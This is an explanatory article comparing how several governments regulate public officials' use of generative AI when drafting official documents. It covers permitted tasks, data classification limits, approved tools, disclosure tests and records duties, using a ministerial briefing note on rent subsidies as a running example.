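# Government Rules for Staff Use of Generative AI in Drafting Official Documents

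## What are these rules and who writes them?

Government rules on staff use of generative AI are the policies, guidelines and laws that set out how public officials may use software such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft 365 Copilot to help write official documents. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or code in response to instructions. An official document here means any text a public body produces in its work, from an internal briefing note to a published regulation. Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States have all issued such rules, most of them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and other administrations have followed. A central digital or budget office usually writes the government-wide rules, and individual departments then add their own.

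Most of the rules cover four things: which tasks an official may give to an AI tool; whether readers must be told that AI helped (disclosure); who checks the text for accuracy, sources and fairness (verification); and what the office must keep as evidence of its work (records).

### How a model drafts

Text assistants run on large language models, the kind of generative AI that produces text by predicting what comes next. An official types an instruction, called a prompt. The model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could follow the prompt and the text written so far. The software picks one of the probable candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer, called the output, is complete. The UK Government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* (2023) describes the tool as choosing words "from a series of options it classifies as plausible".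 The choice is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different drafts, as the US Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026) explains. The UK Government's AI Playbook (2025) describes the model as returning the most likely response, which is slightly simplified because most tools deliberately allow some less likely choices.

This process produces accurate statements only indirectly. A model trained on many texts about rent subsidies will mostly complete sentences about them correctly, because correct sentences are common in those texts. Where the training data are thin, the model writes just as fluently but gives what the Interior policy calls its "best estimate", so a sentence's confident tone does not indicate that it is accurate.

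References have a very regular form (surname, year, title, journal), so a model can produce one that looks right in every part for a study that does not exist. This is usually called a fabricated citation, a term that also covers attributing to a real study something that is not in it. Many current tools find real references by searching the web or the user's own files before they answer, but the model still writes the summary of each study and can get it wrong.

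### From drafter to file

Suppose an official in a housing department has to send the minister a five-page briefing note on rent subsidies. The official asks an approved tool for a first draft. An approved tool is an AI service that the department has assessed and cleared for its staff. The draft is well organized and cites three studies.

In most administrations the note then goes through similar stages. The drafter finishes the text. A manager clears it, often with a lawyer and someone from finance. A senior official signs it or sends it to the minister under their own name, taking responsibility for its contents. The office then files the note and the minister's decision in its records system. Departments differ in how many people must clear a paper and how carefully they read it.

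This routine assumes that the drafter has at least opened the studies in the footnotes, an assumption nobody used to have to write down. People who clear a note tend to read for the argument, the legal risk and the cost, and they trust the drafter for the references. If the assistant wrote the paragraph about the three studies, it may be that nobody from the drafter to the minister has read any of them, and the note would look the same if they had.

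### The layers of rules

Several kinds of rule apply to the rent-subsidy note at once. Some of them are much older than generative AI.

| Layer | Where it touches the note | Force | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-wide AI policy | Before drafting, through the duties it places on the department | Varies from binding to advisory, sometimes within one text | The central office that issued it, mostly by asking departments for reports |
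| The department's own AI policy | Drafting and clearance | An employer's instruction to staff | Managers, through discipline or by withdrawing access |
| Security classification | The prompt, and any file the official attaches | Binding, with criminal law behind the gravest breaches | Security officers and, rarely, prosecutors |
| Code of conduct | Signature, and any later correction | Binding as a condition of employment, often under statute | The employer, or an independent commission |
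| Archive and records law | Filing | Statute | The national archives and the courts |

Government-wide policies vary most. Australia's policy on AI in government, run by the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), is binding on all non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are broadly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth itself (DTA, 2026). The defence portfolio and the intelligence community have exceptions, and corporate entities may choose to follow the policy. The British Playbook is looser. It consists of ten principles and a long explanation, mostly worded as "should". It generally uses "must" where another duty applies, such as the requirement that central departments publish details of the algorithmic tools they use in making decisions. Its tenth principle refers staff to their own organisation's policies, especially on security and data handling.

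For the official with the briefing note, the department's policy usually matters most. The Interior policy covers employees, contractors and affiliates, and it supplements the government-wide rules. Human review is "required practice" for any output that ends up in an official document, while acknowledging AI help is a "should". Material for internal deliberation counts as official content under the policy, so a note to a minister would qualify. The policy contains no penalties, so a manager has to rely on the ordinary disciplinary rules.

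Those ordinary rules carry more force than the AI policies. The UK's Civil Service Code, which has a statutory basis in a 2010 Act and forms part of civil servants' terms of employment, requires them to set out facts truthfully and correct errors as soon as possible. Australia's Public Service Act 1999 contains a code of conduct with sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal. An official who discovers that one of the three studies does not exist and leaves it in the note has breached the UK code, even if the department has no AI policy.

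Secrecy rules also cover AI tools, so an official who may not send a classified paper to an outside company may not paste it into that company's chatbot either. Records law likewise applies whatever technology an agency uses. In the United States, the Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions, and the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA)'s *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* confirms that agencies may dispose of AI-related records only under a schedule NARA has approved.

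The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025), which audits federal bodies for Congress, counted 94 AI-related requirements on US agencies across laws, executive orders and guidance. In an earlier GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials at 10 of 12 selected agencies said that existing federal policy, such as data privacy policy, could hinder the adoption of generative AI.

Members of the public have little power over these rules. The main US memorandum on the subject, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), governs only how agencies use AI and creates no rights for anyone outside them. A tenant who suspects that a chatbot invented the evidence behind a rent-subsidy decision cannot sue under the memorandum, but can use freedom of information law to request documents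 that the public body holds.

### From caution to general access, 2023 to 2026

The first rules came quickly and were cautious. The UK Government published its guidance to civil servants on 29 June 2023. It dealt mainly with public tools, meaning AI services open to anyone, such as the consumer version of ChatGPT. Staff could use them to get an overview of an unfamiliar topic or to summarise a published article for the annex of a briefing. They could not use them to write a paper on a change of policy, because the prompt would reveal what the government intended. Typing the request for the rent-subsidy note into ChatGPT in 2023 would have been almost exactly the kind of use the guidance ruled out.

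Canada followed on 6 September 2023, when Catherine Luelo, then the federal Chief Information Officer, sent the Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) to departmental technology, data and security chiefs with a covering message. She called the guidance preliminary and wrote that federal organisations should explore the tools but "take a cautious approach".

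In January 2024 the UK government replaced its short guidance with the broader *Generative AI Framework for HMG*, which its publishers described as "incomplete" and "dynamic". The Playbook replaced the Framework in February 2025 and extended the same principles from generative AI to all AI. It also has a short passage on agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions with minimal human intervention. Some of its general statements have dated quickly. For example, its remark that AI systems "currently lack reasoning" no longer describes the leading models.

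Since the government opened its online AI Knowledge Hub in May 2025, it has been harder to tell which British text is current. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government on 20 March 2026, stated that the hub "supersedes the AI Playbook" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The UK Government's own digital roadmap describes the hub as bringing together key guidance "like the AI Playbook", which suggests that the Playbook still applies. Both descriptions could be accurate if the hub has replaced the Playbook as the starting point but still hosts its contents. Even so, the official reference point had moved three times in under two years, and a department that based its 2023 policy on the June guidance would by then have been relying on a text the government had replaced.

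During 2025 the emphasis shifted towards getting staff to use the tools. The OMB memorandum of April 2025 encouraged the federal workforce to adopt AI "at all levels" and told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements. Over the following months the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole US government, signed agreements under which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would offer their models to agencies for a dollar or less over the next year. It also launched USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try out the main models. FedScoop, a news outlet that covers federal technology, reported both the agreements and the platform in *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025).

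Australia's revised policy took effect on 15 December 2025 and combines wider use of AI with more duties. It makes basic AI training compulsory for all Australian Public Service staff. Agencies must keep an internal register of the AI uses that fall within the policy, name an accountable owner for each use and assess its impact before deployment. The first of the new requirements began on 15 June 2026, and the rest take effect in December 2026.

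These documents have also spread well beyond the English-speaking administrations that first wrote them. A repository at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia includes a generative AI guide for Brazil's federal civil servants that covers risks, good practice and security criteria. It also includes a guide from Colombia's health-insurance regulator and a manual for the courts of the city of Buenos Aires, so individual agencies and judiciaries are writing these texts as well as governments.

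The Spanish government's *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial* (Guide to the Ethical Adoption of Artificial Intelligence, November 2026 version) starts from the principle that AI does not replace human decisions and that responsibility always rests with people. Much of the guide explains what the European Union's AI Act requires of public bodies. The Act is binding law in every member state, including Ireland, and applies in addition to national rules.

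Greece's guide is the most recent. Skai.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στο Δημόσιο* (2026) reported on 7 December that the government's special secretariat for AI had written it with the Interior Ministry as a common frame of reference for public services. The guide covers drafting documents and translation, among other tasks, and iefimerida.gr's *Οδηγός για τη χρήση της παραγωγικής Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης στο Δημόσιο* (2026) identifies data security and human oversight as its main concerns. Skai.gr says it contains specific rules and conditions, but staff could reasonably take it for advice because the secretariat has put it in the AI literacy and training section of its website.

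### What the United States asked of its agencies

OMB memorandum M-25-21 is meant to get each federal agency to write its own rules. OMB issued it on 3 April 2025 to replace a memorandum from the Biden administration. It applies to all executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators, but not to AI that forms part of a national security system. Each agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer, 180 days to publish a plan for complying with the memorandum, and 270 days to bring its internal policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy into line.

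The wording on generative AI is softer. Within the same 270 days, which ended on 29 December 2025, agencies "should develop" a policy that sets the terms of acceptable use and provides safeguards and oversight. This could be read as an obligation because it appears in a list that opens with "Agency heads must", but its own verb is "should". The passage does not require agencies to publish the policy.

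Nobody appears to have counted how many agencies have published such rules. The closest figures are for compliance plans and AI strategies, which OMB did order agencies to make public. In the autumn of 2025, FedScoop found roughly 20 compliance plans and 14 AI strategies across 22 agencies. It could find neither document for nine of the two dozen or so largest agencies, although the deadline had passed on 30 September. NASA and the Justice Department both mentioned the government shutdown when reporters asked. The request for staff rules was softer and did not require publication, so it probably did not produce a fuller public record.

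Two agencies show why these policies would be difficult to count. The National Archives has internal guidance for its staff on an approved AI assistant. The public knows of it from a few lines by the agency's chief AI officer, Shakir (2025), in *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*. Staff may use the assistant only for agency business and not with classified or sensitive data, and a person must review every output. The Interior Department published its full policy online, but its officials signed it on 18 February 2026, seven weeks after the 270-day deadline. A count of published policies would miss the National Archives, and one taken at the deadline would also have missed Interior.

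Agencies were already keeping such policies internal before M-25-21. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, reviewed 31 agency compliance plans under the earlier memorandum and complained that many cited policies the public could not read. Agencies have also been slow to write generative AI policies, and officials at four of them told GAO that rapid changes in the technology complicate the work.

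### How many officials use the tools

Good figures on use are scarcer than figures on training and projects. GAO found that the number of generative AI uses reported by federal agencies rose ninefold between 2023 and 2024, but a single reported use may serve five people or fifty thousand. In the UK, Baroness Lloyd said in her answer that more than 221,000 civil servants, out of a little over half a million, took part in a training initiative called AI for All between October 2025 and February 2026. The training covered drafting advice and correspondence, among other skills, but some participants may not have used an assistant since.

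In the United States, the official inventories are unlikely to fill the gap. Agencies must list their AI uses every year, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has them report ordinary commercial products only in consolidated form, because OMB considers it impractical to list every use. If an off-the-shelf assistant drafted the rent-subsidy note, the inventory would cover it only through a general certification that the agency uses software of that kind.

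## What may officials use generative AI for?

Governments limit staff use of generative AI by restricting the tasks, the tools and the information that an official may type in. A rule against a task may exist to protect information. In 2023, for example, the UK Government banned staff from writing policy papers with public tools because of the information that would go into the prompt. That reason does not apply to an approved tool that keeps the text under government control, and administrations disagree about whether there is any other reason to ban the task.

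### What may an official type in?

In 2023 the UK Government told civil servants never to put sensitive information or personal data into tools such as ChatGPT, explaining that it had no oversight of what the companies did with the text. The ban also covered anything that would reveal what the government intended to do, even if it was not classified. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre had gone further a few weeks earlier. Its *Cyber Security Guidance on Generative AI for Public Sector Bodies* (2023) ruled out entering "any government information".

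The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*, which the Digital Transformation Agency published in October 2025, lets staff enter information marked OFFICIAL into public tools if their agency agrees. Staff must not enter personal information, text under third-party copyright, or anything marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or higher.

This rule depends on security classification. The person who creates a document judges how much harm its release would do and marks it accordingly. In Australia the scale runs from OFFICIAL, for routine business, through OFFICIAL: Sensitive and PROTECTED to SECRET and TOP SECRET. The marking determines which computer systems may hold the document and who may receive it, so the DTA only had to decide where on the scale public chatbots belong, and staff do not have to study each company's privacy terms. The Government of Canada's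 *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your daily work*, a one-page reminder for staff, sets a similar cut-off, limiting public tools to "suitable unclassified information" and excluding protected and personal information.

Classification works less well for prompts than for documents, because a prompt has no marking until someone assesses it. A question to a chatbot about the effects of halving rent subsidies could contain only public facts and still suggest that ministers were considering a cut. The British test of whether a prompt reveals the government's intent covers this case directly. Under the Australian rule, the official has to recognise that the question itself deserves a higher marking. The DTA also tells staff to assume that anything they enter could become public. Plenty of OFFICIAL material is unpublished, so an official who took this literally would enter much less than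 the rule permits.

Scottish Government staff must not ask questions containing terms from which someone could infer future policy, Villegas (2025) reported in *Scottish civil servants told not to discuss policy with ChatGPT*. The guidance, which The Herald newspaper obtained through a freedom of information request, gives the example of asking what might happen if the Scottish Government set the driving age to 12. The question about halving rent subsidies would break the same rule if it named the Scottish Government.

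The Scottish guidance gives a weak reason for not asking such a question. It compares generative AI to "a giant database" in which the question would link the government with the idea in other users' results. A prompt does not enter the model unless the company later trains on it, and even then one question would have very little effect on what other people see. The better reason, which the NCSC gave in 2023, is that the company may keep a copy of the question attached to the user's account, and a criminal could steal it.

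### Why Australia relaxed its position

The October 2025 guidance replaced more cautious interim advice. The DTA (2025) argued in its announcement that restricting access does not remove demand and leaves staff unprepared for a technology they will meet anyway. Search engines and office software now include generative AI, so staff may use it without noticing. Lucy Poole, the DTA's deputy chief executive, said the agency did not want staff "using these tools without proper advice".

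The Department of Home Affairs, which is responsible for protective security, made the change practical with a security advisory, *OFFICIAL Information Use with Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The advisory clears products from OpenAI, Anthropic and 16 certified hosting companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Before giving staff access to a product from any other provider, an agency must have the risk of foreign ownership or control assessed. Agencies must also put every product through their normal process for authorising technology.

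*Not sensitive?*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Mallesons, points out that the advisory contains mandatory conditions for agencies, while the DTA mostly encourages. Agencies can still refuse access altogether. For those that allow it, the Australian Government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* recommends warning screens, software that blocks file uploads, and data loss prevention tools, which check outgoing text for sensitive material. These technical controls work only on the agency's own systems, so an official can get around them with a personal phone.

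### Approved tools and public tools

An approved tool may run on the same model as a public one. The differences are mostly in the contract and the settings, which determine who can see the text, how long the company keeps it and whether it may train on it. The two kinds of tool can also have similar names. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an enterprise product that some Australian agencies use, while Microsoft Copilot is a public tool for individuals. The DTA warns staff that such tools can look alike.

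Ireland's May 2025 guidelines ban by default generative AI tools that are available to anyone and not under a government contract. In *GenAI in the public sector*, Sanchez-Graells welcomed this position and found the same default in the Netherlands. Sanchez-Graells is concerned that AI reaches officials through free websites and updates to software they already have. Ireland's Department of Enterprise chose Microsoft's Copilot Chat as its preferred tool because it keeps the department's data private and does not use it for training. According to eolas Magazine's *Government survey*, which collected statements from departments up to May 2025, Enterprise staff may use another application only if a risk assessment confirms similar protection.

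Singapore's government provides its own general chatbot, Pair Chat, which about 80% of its 150,000 public officers had used by November 2025 (Ministry of Digital Development and Information [MDDI], 2025). In a July 2026 parliamentary answer on classified and unclassified data, the ministry said that more sensitive data requires greater technical and contractual safeguards (MDDI, 2026).

Even approved tools may be used only with certain kinds of information. The US state of Oregon expressly permits drafting documents with generative AI, but it restricts Copilot and similar tools to its two lowest data levels, "Published" and "Limited", so an official there could not use an approved assistant for a confidential note.

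Administrations differ on whether staff should register for these tools with a work email address. Canada advises it, while the NCSC's 2023 list forbade it unless the department had an approved enterprise version.

### Which tasks may the tool do?

The rules on tasks vary more, and Ireland's guidance alone spans most of the range. In its 2023 list, the NCSC told staff not to use generative AI to answer representations made to ministers, and not to rely on it to "directly create, design or draft" government policy. In February 2025 the Finance Minister said in a written answer to the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, that this guidance recommended against using AI even to assist in designing or drafting policy. Unlike the minister's version, the original wording arguably allows an official to use AI for a first draft and then rewrite it.

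Three months later the Department of Public Expenditure published the new guidelines, which were much more permissive. The Journal's *AI can be used to create drafts of government reports* (2025) lists draft reports, summaries of long documents and policy analysis among the permitted uses.

Departments had already taken different approaches. The Irish Times' *Government departments and agencies take mixed approach to AI, survey finds* (2025) covered replies that 18 departments and 40 other bodies sent to Malcolm Byrne, a member of parliament, in January 2025. Fourteen departments ruled out using AI to design or formulate legislation. The Department of Agriculture did not permit generative AI, while Teagasc, the agriculture and food development authority, was using large language models. Byrne criticised the replies for "an abundance of caution" and wanted AI to take over mundane tasks so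 staff could concentrate on policy.

The Irish Times reported in *Artificial intelligence to be used in drafting Government department documents* (2025) that by May the Department of Enterprise's minister expected staff to use AI for research and for initial drafts or layouts of documents. But the department had not identified any use for it in drafting legislation.

Irish civil servants still may not use AI to generate answers to questions from members of parliament (TDs) or the media, a ban set out in the NCSC's 2023 guidance. Departments confirmed this to the Irish Examiner in August 2026, while saying that staff may use certain AI tools (Hosford, 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*). The NCSC now lists its 2023 guidance as deprecated and refers readers to documents such as its *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), which covers the cyber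 security side of the public expenditure department's guidelines.

The original justification for the rule against using generative AI to answer parliamentary questions was mainly reputational. The NCSC worried that the query itself could embarrass the organisation, and gave parliamentary questions as an example of a use to rule out. A better argument for the rule is that ministers answer to parliament for the accuracy of their replies, which members cannot easily check because they asked for information they did not have.

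Singapore, by contrast, allows AI for a closely related task, replying to residents. In May 2026 a member of parliament asked whether frontline civil servants use AI to help write accurate and tactful replies. The ministry confirmed that officers use AI tools to serve the public (MDDI, 2026). It said the government tests tools for safety and accuracy before officers get them, bars officers from putting sensitive or classified information into unapproved systems, and holds them responsible for the replies they draft. The ministry published no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how well these safeguards work.

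By August 2026, almost 70% of Singapore's public officers regularly used AI tools to analyse information, prepare drafts and support document processing, according to an answer from MDDI (2026).

Elsewhere, officials may often use AI to help with a document but not to write the policy itself. In Northern Ireland, the First Minister and deputy First Minister reported in May 2026 that their department had used approved tools to draft and refine briefing materials. McGlone (2026), the Assembly member who asked the question, published their answer in *FMdFM Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The agriculture and environment department gave a narrower answer, published in McGlone (2026), *DAERA Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its staff had used AI to summarise reports, help develop documents and support the initial analysis of consultation data, but not "to directly draft" legislation or policy.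 The word "directly" matters because an assistant that summarises consultation responses has some influence on the policy that follows, even if a person writes every sentence of it.

Hilary Benn, the UK's Northern Ireland Secretary, said in April 2026 that officials drafting legislation most commonly use generative AI to check, critique and interrogate drafts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland Office* (2026). When they use it this way, a person still writes the first draft.

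The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft federal transport regulations. A regulation binds the public, so a drafting error can do more damage than one in an internal note. But a US agency normally has to publish a proposed regulation, invite comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike down a rule that the agency cannot justify. This gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes, which they would not have with a briefing note. It also requires officials to defend reasoning that they may not have worked out themselves.

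### Training and registration before use

The clearest rule that training must come first, and one of the oldest, is the NCSC's 2023 recommendation that Irish departments permit no staff use until they had assessed the risks, adopted a policy and made staff aware of safe practice. In January 2025, only half of the departments had provided or planned training, and only about a third had or planned a policy of their own. The Government of Ireland's *Minister Chambers launches guidelines on the use of AI* describes the free courses and a tutorial from the Institute of Public Administration that accompanied the May 2025 guidelines.

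Other administrations tie training to access more loosely. Australia's October 2025 guidance lists training as a good practice but does not require staff to take the compulsory AI course before opening a public tool. Canada refers staff to a course at its school for public servants. Northern Ireland's Justice Department has added responsible use of AI to its mandatory data-handling training (McGlone, 2026, *Department of Justice staff training on the use of Artificial Intelligence*). This is sensible, since pasting the wrong file into a chatbot is the mistake such training can most easily prevent.

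Registration generally covers tools or types of use, not individual documents. A single briefing note is unlikely to get its own entry in the internal registers that Australian agencies must keep. The Irish Department of Enterprise told eolas Magazine that it does not record exactly what individual staff use generative AI for. A manager who wants to know whether an AI tool drafted a particular paragraph will usually have to ask the drafter.

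### Do narrow limits protect anything?

Secrecy is a strong reason to limit the use of public AI tools, because a department cannot recall text it has given to an outside company. It is a much weaker reason to ban AI for particular tasks, because drafting a note with an assistant the department has cleared for the note's level of classification discloses nothing new.

The argument that officials should use their own judgement applies even to a perfectly secure tool. Someone who writes a first draft on rent subsidies has to decide which options to include and which evidence matters. If an AI tool writes that draft, the official edits a finished case and may never think of an option the draft left out. The argument is strongest for policy advice and weakest for a table of figures or a plain-English summary, so it supports limits on particular tasks better than a general ban.

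Accountability is a weaker argument for banning AI drafting than it first appears. Australia and Singapore both hold officials responsible for whatever they send, with or without AI, and Australia adds that generative AI must not make final decisions on government advice. A ban lets a minister tell parliament that people wrote the answer, but nobody can confirm this by reading it.

Australian officials argue against narrow limits on the grounds that "restrictive policies drive significant shadow usage", meaning unapproved use. They give no figures, but the claim is plausible because chatbots are free and officials facing a deadline can use them on their phones without permission. Singapore's figures show that staff will use an approved tool when they have one, but not whether use of unapproved tools fell as a result.

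The argument is still persuasive against blocking every tool, because staff who turn to outside tools lose the protection of a government contract, and their employer can no longer see what they are doing. It is weaker against Ireland's ban on AI answers to parliament, because departments there let staff use some AI tools for other work. But an official with an approved assistant already open can break the Irish ban in seconds, and the finished answer will probably look the same as one written without AI.

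### What the rules allow for the rent-subsidy note

The note concerns a decision the minister has not yet made, so most administrations would treat it as sensitive even though the three studies are public.

| Administration | First draft with an approved assistant | Help from a public tool |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes, if the agency has cleared the tool for the note's classification | Only for OFFICIAL material, if the agency agrees; no pasting of copyright text |
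| Canada | Depends on the department's guidance | Only with suitable unclassified information |
| Ireland | Depends on the department | No, by default |
| Singapore | Yes, within the limits set for the data | Not with sensitive or classified information |
| United Kingdom | Yes, if the department's policy permits it | Not if the prompt would reveal undecided policy |
| United States | Depends on the agency; Interior permits it with human review | Depends on the agency |

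The three studies show how the limits can work against each other. Britain's 2023 guidance let officials summarise published articles with ChatGPT. The newer Australian guidance is more permissive about government information, but it would stop an official from pasting in the full text of a study if a publisher holds the copyright. The official could still ask a public tool about the study by name, but that is a riskier way to get a summary because the tool may not have access to the text.

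In Ireland, whether officials could use generative AI to write a first draft would have depended on their department. The Department of Housing told eolas Magazine in May 2025 that it did not use ChatGPT or any other AI to conduct business, so its officials would have had to write the draft themselves. Officials at the Department of Enterprise could have used Copilot Chat.

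## When must officials disclose that AI helped write a document?

AI-drafted text usually looks like any other text, so managers and readers depend on the drafter to tell them that AI was used. Governments differ on when drafters must disclose this, and many of their rules don't specify whom to tell or what to say.

### What triggers disclosure?

The broadest disclosure rules cover any use of AI. Australia's National AI Centre, a government body that helps organisations adopt the technology, has such a rule for its own publications. According to its *AI transparency statement*, everything staff generate, modify or enhance with AI should carry a visible label, even if the tool only checked the spelling.

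Other rules apply only if AI made a substantial contribution. In *Be clear about AI-generated content*, the centre advises businesses to be transparent when AI created most of the content, changed existing content or changed its possible meaning. The amount of text AI wrote or changed is a poor guide on its own, because a small edit, such as changing "did" to "did not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

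Some departments require disclosure when AI-generated text significantly affects a decision. This focuses disclosure on the documents that matter most, but the drafter has to predict how much a note will influence the minister.

Another approach is to require disclosure only when no person has reviewed the text. The National Archives of Australia, in *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, tells agencies to record in a file's metadata that AI produced a text if they accept it as final without further human review. The theory behind such rules is that whoever checks and approves a text is responsible for it, whatever its origin.

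Contact with the public is the least disputed reason to require disclosure. The UK Government tells departments to identify automated replies, and Canada has a similar rule. A briefing note to a minister would not require disclosure on this basis.

### Who has to know?

Officials can disclose AI use to their manager or to the reader, or rely on their department to disclose it to the public through a register. Telling the manager matters most for accuracy, because a manager who knows that AI summarised a set of studies can ask whether anyone has read them. In its one-page summary for staff, the Government of Canada tells them to inform their manager and mark the final product. The Canada School of Public Service, which trains federal staff, also advises them to tell their manager but describes telling readers only as good practice.

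Public registers list the AI tools that governments use, rather than the documents those tools helped write. In Britain, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) requires central government departments, and the arm's-length bodies within its scope, to document the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making and make that information easy for the public to find. The UK Government encourages other public bodies to use the standard but does not yet require it. Canada has a public AI Register, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026) cites as evidence of transparency. In Australia, agencies publish AI transparency statements that describe their overall use of AI.

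It is unclear whether the British standard would cover the assistant that drafted the rent-subsidy note. The Playbook describes the standard as particularly relevant to tools that play a direct or indirect part in decision-making, and an assistant that drafts advice to ministers arguably plays an indirect one. But even a complete entry in the register would describe the assistant once for all its users, so the minister would not learn from it that AI had written the paragraph about the three studies.

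### The Australian Department of Finance test

Australia's Department of Finance has one of the most detailed tests, set out in staff guidance it released under freedom of information law. The two released versions date from March and April 2026, according to *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* in the trade publication IDM. Finance asks staff to apply "sound judgment", then lists three situations in which they need not disclose AI use and four in which they must.

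| Finance's rule | Situation | The rent-subsidy note |
|---|---|---|
| Need not disclose | AI did routine drafting or summarising, and a staff member reviewed and approved the final content | Arguably applies, because a manager clears the note |
| Need not disclose | The text is internal, administrative or low-risk, and has no bearing on decisions or on what the public is told | Does not apply: the note is internal, but its purpose is to influence a decision |
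| Need not disclose | The content carries a clear "draft" marking and will undergo substantive editing before use | Applies only until the note is final |
| Must disclose | AI-generated content significantly influences decision-making, including policy and advice | Probably applies |
| Must disclose | Someone could reasonably mistake the content for human work, particularly if it refers to real people, places or events | Applies: the note is in ordinary prose and cites real researchers, if the studies exist |
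| Must disclose | No subject matter expert has reviewed the content | Depends on whether anyone who clears the note knows the research |
| Must disclose | Legal or ethical obligations require it | Depends on those obligations |

The note falls under both lists. Briefing ministers is routine work in a housing department, and a manager reviews and approves each note, so the drafter could decide not to mention AI. The note is also policy advice, so the drafter could decide that disclosure is compulsory. Finance does not explain which list takes priority. The better reading is that the drafter must disclose, because an exemption for routine drafting does not cancel a duty that arises from the note's influence. But an official in a hurry could easily apply the first exemption that seems to fit and not disclose.

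The rule about content that someone could mistake for human work would remove most of the exemptions if staff took it literally. It would cover almost any fluent text from a language model, including a summary that a manager has approved or an invitation to a meeting. Finance may have been thinking of invented quotations or realistic images, since the wording specifically mentions real people, places and events.

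The rules are also inconsistent about who must review a document. Review by any staff member exempts routine drafting from disclosure, but staff must disclose if no subject matter expert has reviewed the content. If only a manager who knows nothing about housing economics approved the note, it would qualify for the exemption, yet staff would still have to disclose because no expert had reviewed it. For the three studies, the expert rule is more useful because it depends on whether someone competent has reviewed the content.

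The exemption for drafts has a practical flaw. An official may pass a document marked "draft" to a colleague without mentioning that AI helped write it. The colleague edits it, removes the word "draft" and sends it up for signature. The duty to disclose may then apply, but the only person who knows AI was used is no longer handling the document.

The clause on legal and ethical obligations is meant to stop staff from using the exemptions to avoid duties they already have. It creates no new duties.

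Finance's test also doesn't specify whom to tell or what wording to use. For disclosure, the department refers staff to the National Archives, whose guidance is mainly about which records to keep. The archives tells staff to flag AI content that nobody has reviewed, but the flag goes into the records system, where a minister reading the note would not see it.

### What Australia asked for in 2023

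Australia's earlier government-wide advice suggested that staff label AI-assisted documents but did not tell them to. In its *Interim guidance for agencies on government use of generative Artificial Intelligence platforms* (2023), published in July, the Digital Transformation Agency wrote that it should be clear when government is using AI tools to inform its activities, and that staff "could consider" marking briefings and official communications. This is weaker than the summary in iTnews' *Government's "interim" generative AI guide emphasises low-risk use cases*, which described the guidance as telling staff to disclose AI's "role in any activity". The agency kept its wording almost unchanged in its November update, the *Interim guidance on government use of public generative AI tools* (2023).

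Openness was therefore expected, and a label was one optional way to provide it. The guidance also dealt only with public tools that an agency had not assessed for security, so strictly it would not have covered a note that an official drafted with an approved assistant, although an agency could still apply the same idea.

The guidance that replaced it in October 2025 has three principles for staff, none of which mentions marking documents. The Australian Government tells staff to be able to explain, justify and take ownership of their advice, which an official could do without mentioning AI unless someone asked. Agencies have set different labelling rules, even under the same government-wide AI policy. At Finance, a routine summary that a colleague has approved needs no label, while at the National AI Centre even a spelling check gets one.

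### Does reviewed text need a label in Britain?

British officials can find at least three answers. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), then the government's central digital policy unit, summarised the earliest advice in *The use of generative AI in government* (2023): staff should check AI output and cite it "appropriately".

The UK Government's 2025 Playbook is clearest about automated replies, suggesting that a chatbot's answer include a line such as "this response has been written by an automated AI chatbot". Its ethics chapter recommends more broadly that teams "clearly signpost when AI has been used to create content". That advice makes no exception for text that a person has reviewed, so at face value it covers the briefing note. But it is only a recommendation, in a chapter mostly about building AI systems, and it does not explain how much help from AI counts as creating content.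 An official who had rewritten most of the assistant's draft could reasonably conclude that a person had created the note.

The Government Digital Service's *Using AI ethically and sustainably* sets a stricter rule, requiring staff to "tell people you've used AI to help or edit content". This would cover a grammar check on a note written entirely by a person. The page is on the AI Knowledge Hub, the website that a minister has said supersedes the Playbook. However, it is still labelled "draft" and does not specify whom staff should tell, so it is weak evidence of what departments currently expect.

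Press officers and campaign teams have a looser rule. In its August 2025 policy, Government Communications promises to get written consent before using AI to copy a real person's likeness, and to tell people when they are dealing with an AI-powered service. It will declare its other uses of generative AI "when doing so supports the key messages of a campaign". People must oversee everything it publishes, but a press release that AI drafted and a press officer checked needs no label unless the label would help the campaign.

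This is a strange test for transparency, because it depends on the government's interest in the message. If readers would trust a leaflet less if they knew AI wrote it, the policy gives communicators no reason to tell them. Government Communications has also committed to following the Playbook, whose advice on signposting has no such condition.

### Canada's notice on its own advice

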